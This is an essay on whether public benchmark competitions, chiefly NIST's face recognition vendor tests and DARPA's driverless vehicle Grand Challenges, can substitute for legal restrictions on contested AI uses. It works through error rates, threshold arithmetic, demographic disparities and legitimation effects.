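# Can public benchmark competitions substitute for restrictions on contested AI uses?

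## Benchmark competitions, restrictions and the claim that one can replace the other

A legislature deciding how to handle a disputed use of artificial intelligence, such as police searching for suspects with face recognition software, can ban the use, limit it, or have the products tested and let police use the ones that do well. Testing appeals to lawmakers who are still unsure what the problem is. In New Jersey, the sponsors of bills on police use of AI wanted to learn how officers use face recognition before choosing any restrictions, according to Janoski (2026), *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*. Nearly every bill on face recognition already requires some check that the technology "works as billed", according to *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), a white paper from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

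The question of whether a test can replace a restriction now also arises for safety tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

### Competitions and restrictions

*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a measure of performance. In a benchmark competition, several developers' systems do the same task on the same data, and a public organiser scores them all by the same rule.

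Some competitions are vendor tests, which score commercial or near-commercial products and publish the results by company name. The best known are the face recognition tests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has run since 2000. Research evaluations score experimental systems so that a field can learn which methods work. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which began in 1992, teams run their search systems on the same documents and questions, and NIST judges the results (NIST, *About TREC*). Prize challenges pay the winners, usually to speed up a technology. DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million in its 2004 *Grand Challenge* for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, has run forecasting contests of this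 kind, including the 2021 *Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, in which entrants predicted which people on parole in Georgia would be arrested again.

"Competition" is a slightly loose word for these benchmarks. Voorhees, in *Using Challenge Problems to Drive Technology*, a set of NIST slides on TREC, prefers "coopetition" because the teams share methods as well as compete. In the trade press, by contrast, Singal (2026) covers NIST's scores as a race between vendors in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening*.

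A restriction is a binding limit on use, and the bluntest one is a ban. A bill reintroduced in the US Congress in September 2026 would bar federal agencies from identifying people by face, voice or gait until Congress passes another law to allow it, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). A moratorium can also have an end date. California's moratorium on face recognition in police cameras lasted three years, after which the state resumed debating whether to regulate or prohibit the practice, according to Bloomberg Government's *California at Crossroads Over Policing and Facial Recognition*.

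Narrower restrictions apply to particular users. One federal bill would ban face recognition only for the two main immigration enforcement agencies, according to *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026). A licence requirement applies to the seller instead. The framework in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal, 2026) would require every AI company to have a federal charter to do business in the United States.

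Other rules govern purpose and procedure. The U.S. Congress' *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025), a House bill from July 2025, would require police to get a court order for most searches of photo databases. It would bar them from running face recognition on body camera images or using it to track people through video footage, and a match could not be the sole ground for an arrest.

The same bill contains a gate, a rule that makes a test result a condition of purchase, use or release. Police could use only systems that undergo a yearly NIST test and reach a "sufficiently high level of accuracy", which the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division would have to define. The bill also calls for a yearly operational test of the complete system, including the people who review its matches, under the conditions in which officers use it. British immigration enforcement similarly combines accuracy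 thresholds for live face recognition with safeguards on who goes on a watchlist, according to McConvey (2026), in *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement*.

A rule that a system must pass a benchmark test before it is used is itself a restriction. Without a law, a contract or an agency policy behind it, a competition binds nobody, and a police department can buy the lowest-scoring system. The claim that competitions can replace restrictions can therefore mean either publishing scores without passing any law or passing a law whose only condition is the score.

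### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

An email spam filter gives each message a score from 0 to 100 for how much it resembles junk, and moves every message that scores above a chosen threshold to the junk folder. A junk message that lands there is a true positive, a message from a friend that lands there is a false positive, and a junk message that reaches the inbox is a false negative.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive, of which 100 are junk (the figures are invented). With the threshold at 60, the filter catches 95 of the junk messages and throws out 30 genuine ones. With the threshold at 90, it catches only 70 junk messages but throws out just 2 genuine ones. Raising the threshold therefore cuts the false positive rate from 30 in 900 to 2 in 900 and increases the false negative rate from 5% to 30%. Overall accuracy barely changes, rising from 96.5% to 96.8%. A single accuracy figure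 can therefore hide how often the filter makes each kind of error, which is what the owner of the inbox most wants to know.

Face recognition works in much the same way. The system scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score is above a threshold. Testers measure the false match rate and the false non-match rate, and sometimes report both across a range of thresholds, according to *About Face* (2021), a survey of face recognition evaluations. When police use the system, a false match sends officers after an innocent person, and a false non-match means a missed lead.

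No test can settle which kind of error is worse. In *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)*, Romine, then head of NIST's information technology laboratory, told a congressional committee in January 2020 that the effect of an error depends on the application. A false positive in a one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone, may let an impostor in, while one in a search through a database of many people may lead to a false accusation. Whoever runs the system can also usually change the threshold for a match, and published error rates apply only to the threshold the tester used. A department that sets a lower threshold will get more leads and more false matches.

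### Which objections a score can answer

A contested use is one that a substantial group opposes. People may object that the system could make mistakes, that it could make more mistakes for some groups than for others, that the people who control it could abuse it, or that the use is wrong even when the system works. IANS reported that the sponsors of the 2026 federal ban made all four objections. They cited people wrongly named as suspects, higher error rates for Black, Brown and Asian people, agencies that track and intimidate protesters and immigrants, and constant surveillance without consent.

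A test score is directly relevant to the first of these objections. It is also relevant to unequal error if the organiser knows which group each face belongs to and counts errors separately for each group. NIST did this in 2019, and Romine reported that false positive rates in one-to-one comparisons often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100. Even then, the score measures only performance on the test. Field performance, meaning how well the system and its users do in practice, also depends on the photographs officers have and on who reviews the matches.

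An accuracy score does little to address abuse, and a good one may make matters worse, because an agency that wants to intimidate protesters gets more out of software that recognises them reliably. Other uses are wrong even when the system works. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of software that classifies people as male or female from a photograph. A correct answer can still reinforce stereotypes, and greater accuracy does not help people who are neither, because the categories leave them out. The Stanford HAI white paper explicitly deals only with accuracy in operation and leaves privacy, speech and the power of the state outside its scope.

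Critics of face recognition who rely heavily on its errors have a weaker case when benchmark scores improve. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), a policy paper on the debate over bans, dismisses claims of inaccuracy as out of date or as confusing recognition with a different technology, and cites NIST's finding of dramatic gains. This is a fair reply to someone who objects only to the error rate, at least if the gains carry over to the field, but it doesn't address the objection to being watched.

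Supporters of testing can respond that other rules should deal with abuse while the test deals with error. The Brookings commentary *Mandating fairness and accuracy assessments for law enforcement facial recognition systems* takes roughly this position and makes one of the fuller cases for compulsory NIST testing before police use. It treats testing as one element of a policy on reasonable use, favours keeping existing bans until good rules are in place, and grants that there is "something to" the complaint that a NIST assessment is much too low a bar. This position seems sensible, but it is an argument for having both tests and restrictions.

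### Four routes from a test to safer practice

A test could partly substitute for a restriction in four ways, at least where the concern is error or unequal error rates across groups.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, says NIST's comparisons spur technical improvement through competition, but warns that such tests cannot show how a system will perform in the real world. If developers' products become good enough, a ban based on their errors loses its justification. But the police would also have to adopt the better algorithm and stop using the old one.

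Benchmark results may help buyers choose better systems. The Brookings commentary describes this as a key purpose of compulsory testing, since a purchasing officer cannot compare accuracy figures that each vendor has produced by its own method. Romine advised against thinking of face recognition as either always accurate or always error-prone, because some algorithms make far fewer mistakes than others. Buyers still have to look up the results and weigh them against price and convenience. In addition, the algorithms companies send to NIST are prototypes and may not be on sale in that form.

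Requiring AI products to pass a benchmark may keep bad ones out. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) says regulators hope benchmarks will work like crash tests for cars, but argues that they do not, because AI models often do well on a benchmark without having solved the underlying task. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) similarly warns that under rules that depend partly on benchmark results, such as the EU's AI Act, a model may win approval on a test that has become too easy or that its developer has, in effect, already seen. These objections are weaker when the test closely resembles the use, which is presumably why the House bill adds operational testing to the NIST score. Whoever sets the pass mark must also again weigh missed leads against innocent suspects.

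Finally, competitions may give courts and the public evidence. American forensic laboratories use probabilistic genotyping software to estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Before using it on cases, they must test it to establish the range of samples on which it performs acceptably. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) describes two federal cases in which courts excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside that range. The laboratories had run their own studies rather than compare rival products, but a judge could use a competition's results in the same way. Evidence can also push a legislature towards a ban. The sponsors of the 2026 bill cited a hundredfold gap in false identifications, which is close to what NIST had measured in one-to-one comparisons.

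### Legitimation, the rival explanation

Legitimation occurs when taking part in or passing an official test makes a product or use more acceptable without changing how anyone uses it. This can happen without bad faith, for example when a mayor stops worrying about software after hearing that a federal agency has tested it.

Research on audits, which are independent assessments of a system by outsiders or institutions, includes a similar idea called "audit washing". *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes this as powerful interests using audits to give an impression of accountability without the real thing. The DNA software offers an example here too. Jin and colleagues examined five published laboratory studies against the national standard for such testing and concluded that all five could pass as compliant. None of the five set limits on the software's use, although the standard's developers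 had wanted laboratories to do so wherever the software failed. At least one court had counted compliance with such standards in favour of admitting the software's results.

A test can also change what people argue about. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), which favours benchmarks for judging whether AI could help make weapons, concedes that these benchmarks might legitimise a narrow, state-centred idea of security and draw attention away from harms to civilians. In face recognition, the equivalent would be a debate about error rates that leaves out surveillance.

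Legitimation and real improvement are hard to tell apart because in both cases scores rise, companies advertise them and lawmakers quote them. Distinguishing them requires evidence of changes in who uses a system and for what, its settings, purchases or the number of people harmed, compared with what would have happened without the test. If a test informs buyers, sales should shift from products that scored badly to products that scored well. If it mainly legitimates the technology, total sales may grow, including sales of products that did poorly or never entered. A department changes its practice if it raises its threshold after reading NIST's false positive figures, but not if it only quotes them in a press release. A test can also do both, improving a product while winning acceptance for a use that the improvement does not make right.

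Nobody can observe what would have happened without a public test, so its effect has to be estimated by comparison. In October 2019, Raji and colleagues compared three companies' face analysis products using photographs of 80 celebrities. Earlier public audits had criticised Microsoft and Amazon for how their software classified women and darker-skinned people by gender, and both had since released new versions. On that task, the gap in accuracy between the best-served and worst-served groups was now 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft and 0.50 for Amazon, compared with 19.10 for Clarifai, which had faced no such audit. On estimating age, which the earlier audits had not covered, the gaps for Microsoft and Amazon were still about 29 points, compared with 11 for Clarifai. This suggests that the two larger companies' smaller gaps on gender were not simply a result of making better software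 overall.

The study is small, covering three companies and 80 faces, but the contrast between tasks is hard to explain unless public testing had some effect on the products. The study does not establish whether any police department or other customer then used the software differently. Finding out would require purchase records, system settings and arrest data.

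## How the US government tests face recognition, and what the scores mean

If public testing makes products better, the effect should be visible in face recognition, which the US government has tested repeatedly since 1994.

### From FERET to continuous testing

The programme began with FERET, three evaluations that the Defense Department's counterdrug technology office sponsored in 1994, 1995 and 1996. Face recognition was then at an early stage, and the largest FERET experiment involved 1,196 people.

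By 2000 companies were selling face recognition, and government agencies kept asking how good it was. The counterdrug office, DARPA and the National Institute of Justice sponsored the first Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), in which each system had to compare 13,872 images with one another. Blackburn, Bone and Phillips (2001), in *Evaluation Report*, wrote that vendors and potential customers had been quoting excellent accuracy figures that were "virtually useless" without details of the tests behind them. They also warned against treating their own results as a buyer's guide. They said a buyer should find the experiments closest to the planned use, then test complete systems, including cameras and lighting, in a realistic setting, and finally run a trial in the actual setting. NIST's later tests mostly compare algorithms on stored photographs, which leaves buyers to test complete systems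 themselves.

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, which recognise people by their bodies. NIST carried out FRVT 2002 in response to that law and the Enhanced Border Security Act. Ten firms brought their systems to a naval base in Virginia, where the government supervised the testing. The main test used 121,589 images of 37,437 people from the State Department's archive of Mexican visa photographs. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test 2002*, Phillips, Grother and colleagues (2003) reported that the best systems accepted 90% of pairs showing the same person and 1% of pairs showing different people. The weakest accepted 34% of same-person pairs at the same false accept rate. When one of the two photographs was taken outdoors, the best result fell from 95% to 54%, even if both were taken on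 the same day.

These results went into a report to Congress. In an appendix, NIST and the Justice and State Departments recommended that border systems use fingerprints as well as faces, according to NIST's announcement. In this case, a test informed advice about how to use the technology.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) 2002* says the tests help government and law enforcement agencies decide "where and how facial recognition technology can best be deployed". That purpose includes choosing a product and setting, but not deciding whether police should use the technology at all, which is the question at issue in a ban.

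In 2005 NIST asked companies and universities to improve performance tenfold and released a large amount of data for them to work with (Jackson, 2007, *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics*). Another vendor test followed in 2006. By 2010 the test photographs covered nearly 4 million people, and seven companies and three universities entered, according to NIST's *MBE-STILL Report*. Sixteen organisations entered in 2013.

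Continuous testing replaced these occasional events in 2017. Developers could submit an algorithm whenever it was ready, but no more than once every 120 days, according to Biometric Update's *NIST to launch ongoing face recognition vendor test*. In 2023 NIST split the programme into the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) and another programme for face analysis, such as estimating someone's age.

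### One submission, step by step

A developer can enter for free by sending NIST a compiled software library, which NIST can run but cannot read. The library must use a programming interface that NIST specifies, so that every entry performs the same operations on the same photographs. NIST (2020) describes the entries as prototypes, mostly from the research laboratories of commercial suppliers.

NIST first validates the software and then times it. Only entries that complete both steps go on to the full evaluation, after which NIST publishes the results, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

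In the full evaluation, the software converts each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the face. It then compares templates and gives each pair a similarity score. Developers choose their own scales, so one product's scores may run from 0 to 1 and another's from 300 to 10,000. A score is not the probability that two faces belong to the same person. A threshold of 0.9 therefore has no general meaning. NIST usually compares algorithms by setting each one's threshold to produce the same false positive rate, then counting the misses.

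NIST keeps the photographs secret from developers. Phillips and colleagues explained in their 2003 report that secrecy puts all entrants on an equal footing and makes the test measure the ability to recognise new faces instead of skill at tuning software to a particular set of pictures. The images come from real visa applications, border crossings and arrests, so they are closer to official use than laboratory photographs of volunteers would be. However, they are of much higher quality than many pictures from security cameras.

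NIST publishes the results under each developer's name. It reports error rates for whole datasets, population groups and types of image, along with processing time and memory use. Because the software is a black box, the results show how often an algorithm fails but not why. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2018) states that naming a product does not imply a recommendation or endorsement. Patrick Grother, who has worked on the tests since 2000, likewise said in a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, that the benchmarks are neither certification nor procurement.

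### Four error rates

Verification, or one-to-one comparison, has two error rates. For a threshold T:

- False match rate (FMR) = pairs of different people that score T or higher ÷ all pairs of different people
- False non-match rate (FNMR) = pairs of the same person that score below T ÷ all pairs of the same person

Identification compares one photograph with a gallery of N people, and its error rates count whole searches instead of pairs:

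- False positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone at T or higher ÷ all searches for people outside the gallery
- False negative identification rate (FNIR) = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person at T or higher ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

Identification is the harder task because the software must reject every wrong face in the gallery. If it makes N independent comparisons, each with a false match rate of FMR, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, or roughly N × FMR when that product is small. With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of 100,000 people, nearly 10% of searches for someone not in the gallery will return at least one false match.

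The same arithmetic magnifies differences between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives an invented example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software falsely matches two women once in 100,000 comparisons and two men once in 10 million, and never matches a woman with a man. A search for a woman outside the gallery then has about a 20% chance of returning someone, compared with 0.8% for a man, even though women are a fifth of the gallery. Some algorithms do not fit this formula because they adjust their scores to the gallery or avoid comparing every face. They can keep false positives steady as the gallery grows, but NIST has to test them on actual searches because one-to-one results do not predict how they will behave.

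### Searches with a threshold and searches without one

Some systems return only candidates whose scores reach a threshold, and often return nobody. This suits automated uses such as boarding an aircraft, where staff seldom step in and false positives must be rare.

Police investigators have traditionally set no threshold, which is equivalent to a threshold of zero. The system then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, say eight, however weak the resemblance. If the person in the photograph is not in the gallery, all eight are wrong. The false positive identification rate is therefore 100%, and a human reviewer must rule out the eight people with the help of any other evidence in the case.

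The miss rate, by contrast, is close to zero at this setting if the photographs are good and fairly recent, so a vendor can truthfully advertise near-perfect accuracy for investigative searches. But the miss rate counts only how often the software failed to find someone who was in the database, not how many innocent people it listed, and it lists seven even when the right person comes first.

Users can also lower the threshold when a search returns no one. Grother's talk includes an example based on Clearview AI, whose software searches photographs from the internet. A search with the threshold at 45 returns no one, and the investigator can then lower it to 42 and get two leads. These may be useful, but the false positive rate at 45 no longer applies to them.

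### Why most watch-list alerts can be wrong

In live surveillance, almost everyone who passes the camera is not on the watch list. Suppose a camera scans 100,000 passers-by, of whom 20 are on the list, and the false positive identification rate is 1 in 1,000. About 100 of the other 99,980 people will set off an alert. If the system also recognises 18 of the 20 people on the list, police receive about 118 alerts, and 85% of them point to the wrong person.

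The system in this example raises no alert for 99.9% of the people who are not on the list. Most of its alerts are still wrong, because people who are not on the list outnumber those who are by about 5,000 to 1. A benchmark can estimate the system's error rates, but not how many wanted people will walk past when police use it.

The table shows variations on the example. The last row uses the same crowd and applies the best result from 2002 for a watch list of 300 people, which Phillips and colleagues measured on visa photographs.

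| Setting | False alerts | Correct alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate 1 in 1,000; system finds 18 of 20 | 100 | 18 | 85% |
| Higher threshold: 1 in 10,000; system finds 16 of 20 | 10 | 16 | 38% |
| 1 in 1,000; nobody on the list passes by | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Best system in 2002: 1 in 100; system finds 69% | 1,000 | 14 | 99% |

Better algorithms help here, because a system that produces 10 false alerts is far easier to supervise than one that produces 1,000. Whether 16 correct stops justify 10 wrongful ones may depend on whether the list contains suspected murderers or people with unpaid fines.

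The same algorithm would produce few false alerts at an aircraft gate, because nearly everyone who approaches is in the gallery. This is one reason to be careful when a vendor cites success at airports as evidence for using its software on a street.

### The 2019 demographic study

False alerts are more likely for some demographic groups than others. In December 2019 NIST published the first large study of how one-to-many error rates vary between these groups, along with a study of one-to-one comparisons that was much larger than earlier ones. Together they covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers, a majority of the industry.

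The researchers used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from State Department, Homeland Security and FBI databases, and none from social media or surveillance video. Official records listed each person's age, sex, and either race or country of birth, so the researchers could calculate both kinds of error separately for each group.

According to NIST's announcement, false positive rates in one-to-one comparisons were higher for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, often by the factors of 10 to 100 that Romine later described to Congress. Among algorithms from US developers, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Some algorithms from Asian developers did not have such a large gap between Asian and white faces. For one-to-many searches, the team used 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found the highest false positive rates among African American women. The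 one-to-many result matters more for policing, which relies on such searches.

Some one-to-many algorithms did not show the higher rate for Black women, and the algorithms with the smallest differences between demographic groups were also among the most accurate. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, by the Security Industry Association, a trade group, emphasises six suppliers whose differences in false positives were undetectable. That is good evidence that face recognition systems are not all equally biased, but it reassures only people subject to one of those suppliers' systems.

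Differences in false positives were much larger than differences in misses, and the two have different causes. Poor photography tends to cause misses. For example, dim lighting can hide the features of dark-skinned people, and a camera at the wrong height can photograph tall people at an awkward angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that they can arise when a group is under-represented in the images used to train an algorithm. Better cameras would therefore do little to reduce the differences in false positives.

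This also answers part of a common criticism of NIST's tests, that their photographs are too clean to show how badly the software performs in the field. NIST acknowledges that it does not have images with every kind of defect. But its clean photographs were enough to reveal large differences in false positives, and poor images may increase or reduce those differences depending on the algorithm. The criticism is stronger for misses, because poor images make them more common.

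An average can hide all of this. In the watch-list example, suppose 10,000 of the passers-by belong to a group with a false positive rate of 5.5 in 1,000, while the rate for everyone else is 0.5 in 1,000. The overall rate is still 1 in 1,000, with about 100 false alerts, but 55 of them involve members of that group, who make up a tenth of the crowd.

### What had improved by 2026, and what had not

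Measured accuracy has improved greatly. With the false match rate held at 1 in 1,000, the algorithm in the first test, in 1993, rejected 79% of pairs of photographs of the same person. The figure was 54% in 1997 and 20% in 2002, according to Jackson. The photographs changed between tests, so these numbers give only a rough trend. According to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), the error rate under good conditions is about 1 in 1,000, and error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations.

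Grother illustrated this in his talk with a 2004 portrait of himself, which he placed in a gallery with 12 million other people. Ten algorithms searched the gallery using other photographs of him, including one in shadow and one in full profile, and ranked him first with a high score. He also compared two pictures of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while two from 2024 and 2025 gave scores that pictures of different people reach less than once in 2 million comparisons.

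The remaining misses come mainly from very poor images, injuries, children and long gaps between photographs. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys whose gallery pictures dated from their early teens, ten years before the search. The software still confuses identical twins. Very small images can also cause false positives, because an algorithm with too little detail may give two different people a high score. Grother says that a search will succeed every time if the algorithm is a recent, leading one, the person is in the database, the gallery photograph is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality problems are limited. Police cannot check in advance whether the person is in the database, and the quality of a security camera picture may be too poor.

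Singal reported in August 2026 that gaps in accuracy between vendors were narrowing and that companies were competing on scale and on matching faces in profile. In September, a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, rose to the top ranks of the one-to-many leaderboard (Singal 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*). Different vendors lead on different measures, so a company that claims to be "number one at NIST" should say which test it means.

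Differences between demographic groups have been harder to reduce. In NIST's guide to its leaderboard, one algorithm has a false positive identification rate about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of this gap arises because the test gallery contained about 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances for a false match. Adjusting for that reduces the ratio to roughly 60. For another algorithm in the guide, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for East European women. Some developers have reduced their gaps since 2019, but leading algorithms generally still produce more false positives for women, for Asian and African faces, and for the old and the very young. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, found the same pattern in September's one-to-one results.

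NIST advises agencies to set the threshold for the group with the highest false positive rate. This would reduce false positives for that group but increase misses overall. An agency would also need to know the error rates for the people it will search, and many rely instead on the supplier's recommended threshold.

In October 2026 NIST set a minimum one-to-one accuracy for new participants in its one-to-many test (Singal, 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*). It had already required developers to show high accuracy in one-to-one comparisons first (NIST, 2019). The rule may keep weak algorithms off the leaderboard, but it does not stop police departments from using them, and buyers who see only the leaderboard will no longer find the new entrants that performed worst.

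### How much the tests themselves contributed

The people who ran the tests believe the tests helped research. Phillips and colleagues' full report on FRVT 2002 says that early results, which separated the effects of lighting, pose and time, "spurred research" and identified promising approaches. The claim is plausible, though organisers have a reason to think well of their own programme. Few companies could assemble millions of official photographs to check their work, and NIST now lets them compare their results with their rivals' as often as three times a year. Companies also seem to care about the results. In August 2026 the French firm IDEMIA advertised that it had placed first in searches of 12 million mugshots and had cut its visa search errors by more than 40% since its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

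But other causes probably explain most of the gain. Blackburn and colleagues credited market competition with many advances between FERET and 2000. A larger change came in the mid-2010s with deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples. A developer shows the network pairs of photographs and repeatedly adjusts tens of millions of numbers inside it, so that pairs showing the same person score higher than pairs showing different people. The Federation of American Scientists attributes the substantial gains since then to better network designs, better training methods and more data. One academic collection contains ten million images of about 100,000 people, and some companies have trained on more than 100 million images.

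NIST's vendor tests supplied neither the networks nor the training photographs. The scores are credible because developers cannot train on the sequestered data. The 2005 challenge gave developers data, but it came years before the largest improvements. The results for Asian faces also suggest that training data matters a lot. Grother suggested in 2019 that Asian developers' training photographs might explain why some of their algorithms lacked the usual gap, though NIST did not test this explanation.

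The timing of improvements in face recognition is also some evidence that the tests helped. Error rates halved between 2000 and 2002, well before deep learning dominated the field, and accuracy improved by up to 30% between 2010 and 2013, according to NIST. But companies were also competing for customers in those years, and nearly the whole industry enters NIST's tests, so there is no comparable group of developers who worked without public tests. *Saving Face*, by Raji and colleagues, had a comparison group because it studied a different set of audits, which had criticised Microsoft and Amazon but had not covered Clarifai.

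A weaker check is whether developers fixed the problems that NIST publicised. Some narrowed their demographic gaps after 2019, as one would expect if publicity works. Yet large gaps remain on the leaderboard almost seven years later, while overall accuracy has kept improving. Publishing scores has been a less reliable remedy for unequal error than for error in general, perhaps because equal false positive rates are harder to achieve or because customers don't ask for them.

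The tests have therefore probably sped up progress and helped direct it, without being its main cause. The public benefits only once agencies upgrade, since an agency still running 2014 software has 2014 error rates. Grother names the continued use of old algorithms as a risk and recommends regular upgrades, with contracts that allow for them.

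## What DARPA's prize challenges changed

NIST tests face recognition products that companies already sell or hope to sell soon. DARPA has used prize challenges for problems that no product yet solves, so the effect of a contest is somewhat easier to see. For example, the number of vehicles that crossed a desert by themselves rose from zero in one contest to five in the next.

### Three races for driverless vehicles

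In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2001, Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The act referred to remotely controlled technology, but in 2003 DARPA decided to pursue the goal by offering a prize for vehicles that drive themselves, as it explained in a report to Congress (DARPA 2006).

The first Grand Challenge, in March 2004, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert fastest, within a 10-hour limit. Fifteen vehicles tried, and the best covered about 7 miles. One crashed into a fence, and some never moved.

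DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and tried again, and 195 teams applied. Staff visited 118 of them, tested 43 vehicles at a California speedway and chose 23 for the final, a 132-mile race in Nevada on 8 October 2005. DARPA revealed the route only two hours before the start, which kept teams from tuning their vehicles to it and so served the same purpose as NIST's sequestered photographs. Five vehicles finished. Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen, won in 6 hours, 53 minutes and 8 seconds, about 11 minutes ahead of the next. The fifth finisher, a truck called TerraMax, stopped overnight in the desert and exceeded the time limit.

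Vehicles had to drive themselves, stay on the route and avoid obstacles. DARPA ranked those that finished only by time, so near misses and how a vehicle would behave around pedestrians did not affect the ranking. DARPA's staff handled safety themselves, with a crew that followed each vehicle and used a wireless stop switch if a dangerous situation was developing.

The Urban Challenge of 2007 came closer to ordinary driving. Eleven teams sent vehicles through moving traffic in a staged city in Victorville, California, and six finished. Judges awarded points for time and for following California's driving rules, according to DARPA's retrospective (2014). A team led by Carnegie Mellon University won the $2 million prize.

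### The Army missed its goal and an industry grew anyway

The armed forces fell far short of the 2015 goal. Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, called it "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and difficult, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says*. By August 2012 the Army had cancelled a system that would have let ground robots partly drive themselves over difficult terrain. The cancellation is the subject of *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012), a letter from GAO, Congress's auditor.

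A later programme, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, ended in much the same way. After the Army assessed off-road driving software in June 2024, one official said industry was "nowhere near where people think". The following year the Army planned to halt the programme, in part because it did not want to pay almost $3 million per vehicle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The Army then asked companies about commercial robotic vehicles (Defense Daily, *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort*). As late as November 2026 the Pentagon was only starting to copy Ukraine's wide use of ground robots, and many American models were more complicated than the expendable ones Ukraine buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

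This seems to conflict with what DARPA told Congress in 2006, that the race had shown "conclusively" that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at militarily relevant distances and speeds. Both statements can be true, because DARPA had surveyed the race route, marked out a corridor and set a speed for each stretch, and soldiers in combat seldom have any of that. DARPA conceded that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", and named towns with soldiers on foot as the hard case. In 2020, Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, was still warning the Army not to mistake the "art of the possible" for battlefield reality, according to FedScoop.

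The contest did make military robots more respectable. In December 2005 DARPA displayed the five finishers in the Pentagon's courtyard, and it told Congress that such events had "served to promote acceptance of unmanned ground systems" in the defence community. DARPA openly sought to legitimise the robots, and their acceptance grew well before any change in the vehicles the Army drove.

The larger effect was on civilian cars. According to Buntz (2025), in *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*, Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, went on to launch Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, and people from Carnegie Mellon helped to start Cruise and Zoox. Buntz also credits the challenge with inspiring the firm Velodyne's spinning laser scanner, which became the industry standard, at $75,000 each by 2007. Team DAD had brought a scanner of this kind, with 64 sensors, to the 2005 challenge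 but covered only 26 miles, so a ranking by finishing time would not have reflected the device's value.

It is hard to say how much of the industry would exist without the races, and DARPA acknowledged in 2014 that their effects are not easy to quantify. Later advances in neural networks, maps and cheaper sensors also contributed a lot. Still, particular people connect the races to the industry, which is a more direct link than any available for NIST's face recognition tests. The distance vehicles completed also rose from 7 miles to 132 in 19 months. The 2005 event seems to have been good value at about $7.8 million plus the prize.

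### Showing that a car can drive and showing that it is safe enough

None of this gave anyone permission to put a driverless car on a public road. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) makes that decision, and it adopted its current rules in April 2026. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* bars a manufacturer from deploying a driverless vehicle on public roads until the DMV has approved its application, and the evidence comes from the manufacturer's own driving record.

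A maker of ordinary cars must first test them for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then for another 50,000 without one. It must submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle's hardware, software and operation are safe. It must also submit its collision reports and disclose hard braking and any time a driverless vehicle got stuck. Finally, it must define the conditions the vehicle can handle and certify that the vehicle cannot drive itself outside them.

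A single race cannot establish how reliable a vehicle is. A vehicle that fails at random once every 44 miles on average still has about a 5% chance of completing 132 miles without a failure. If 23 such vehicles start, the chance that at least one finishes is nearly 70%. Stanley was surely more reliable than that, since it had driven many hundreds of miles by itself in testing and four other vehicles also finished the race, but one successful run could not show how much more reliable it was.

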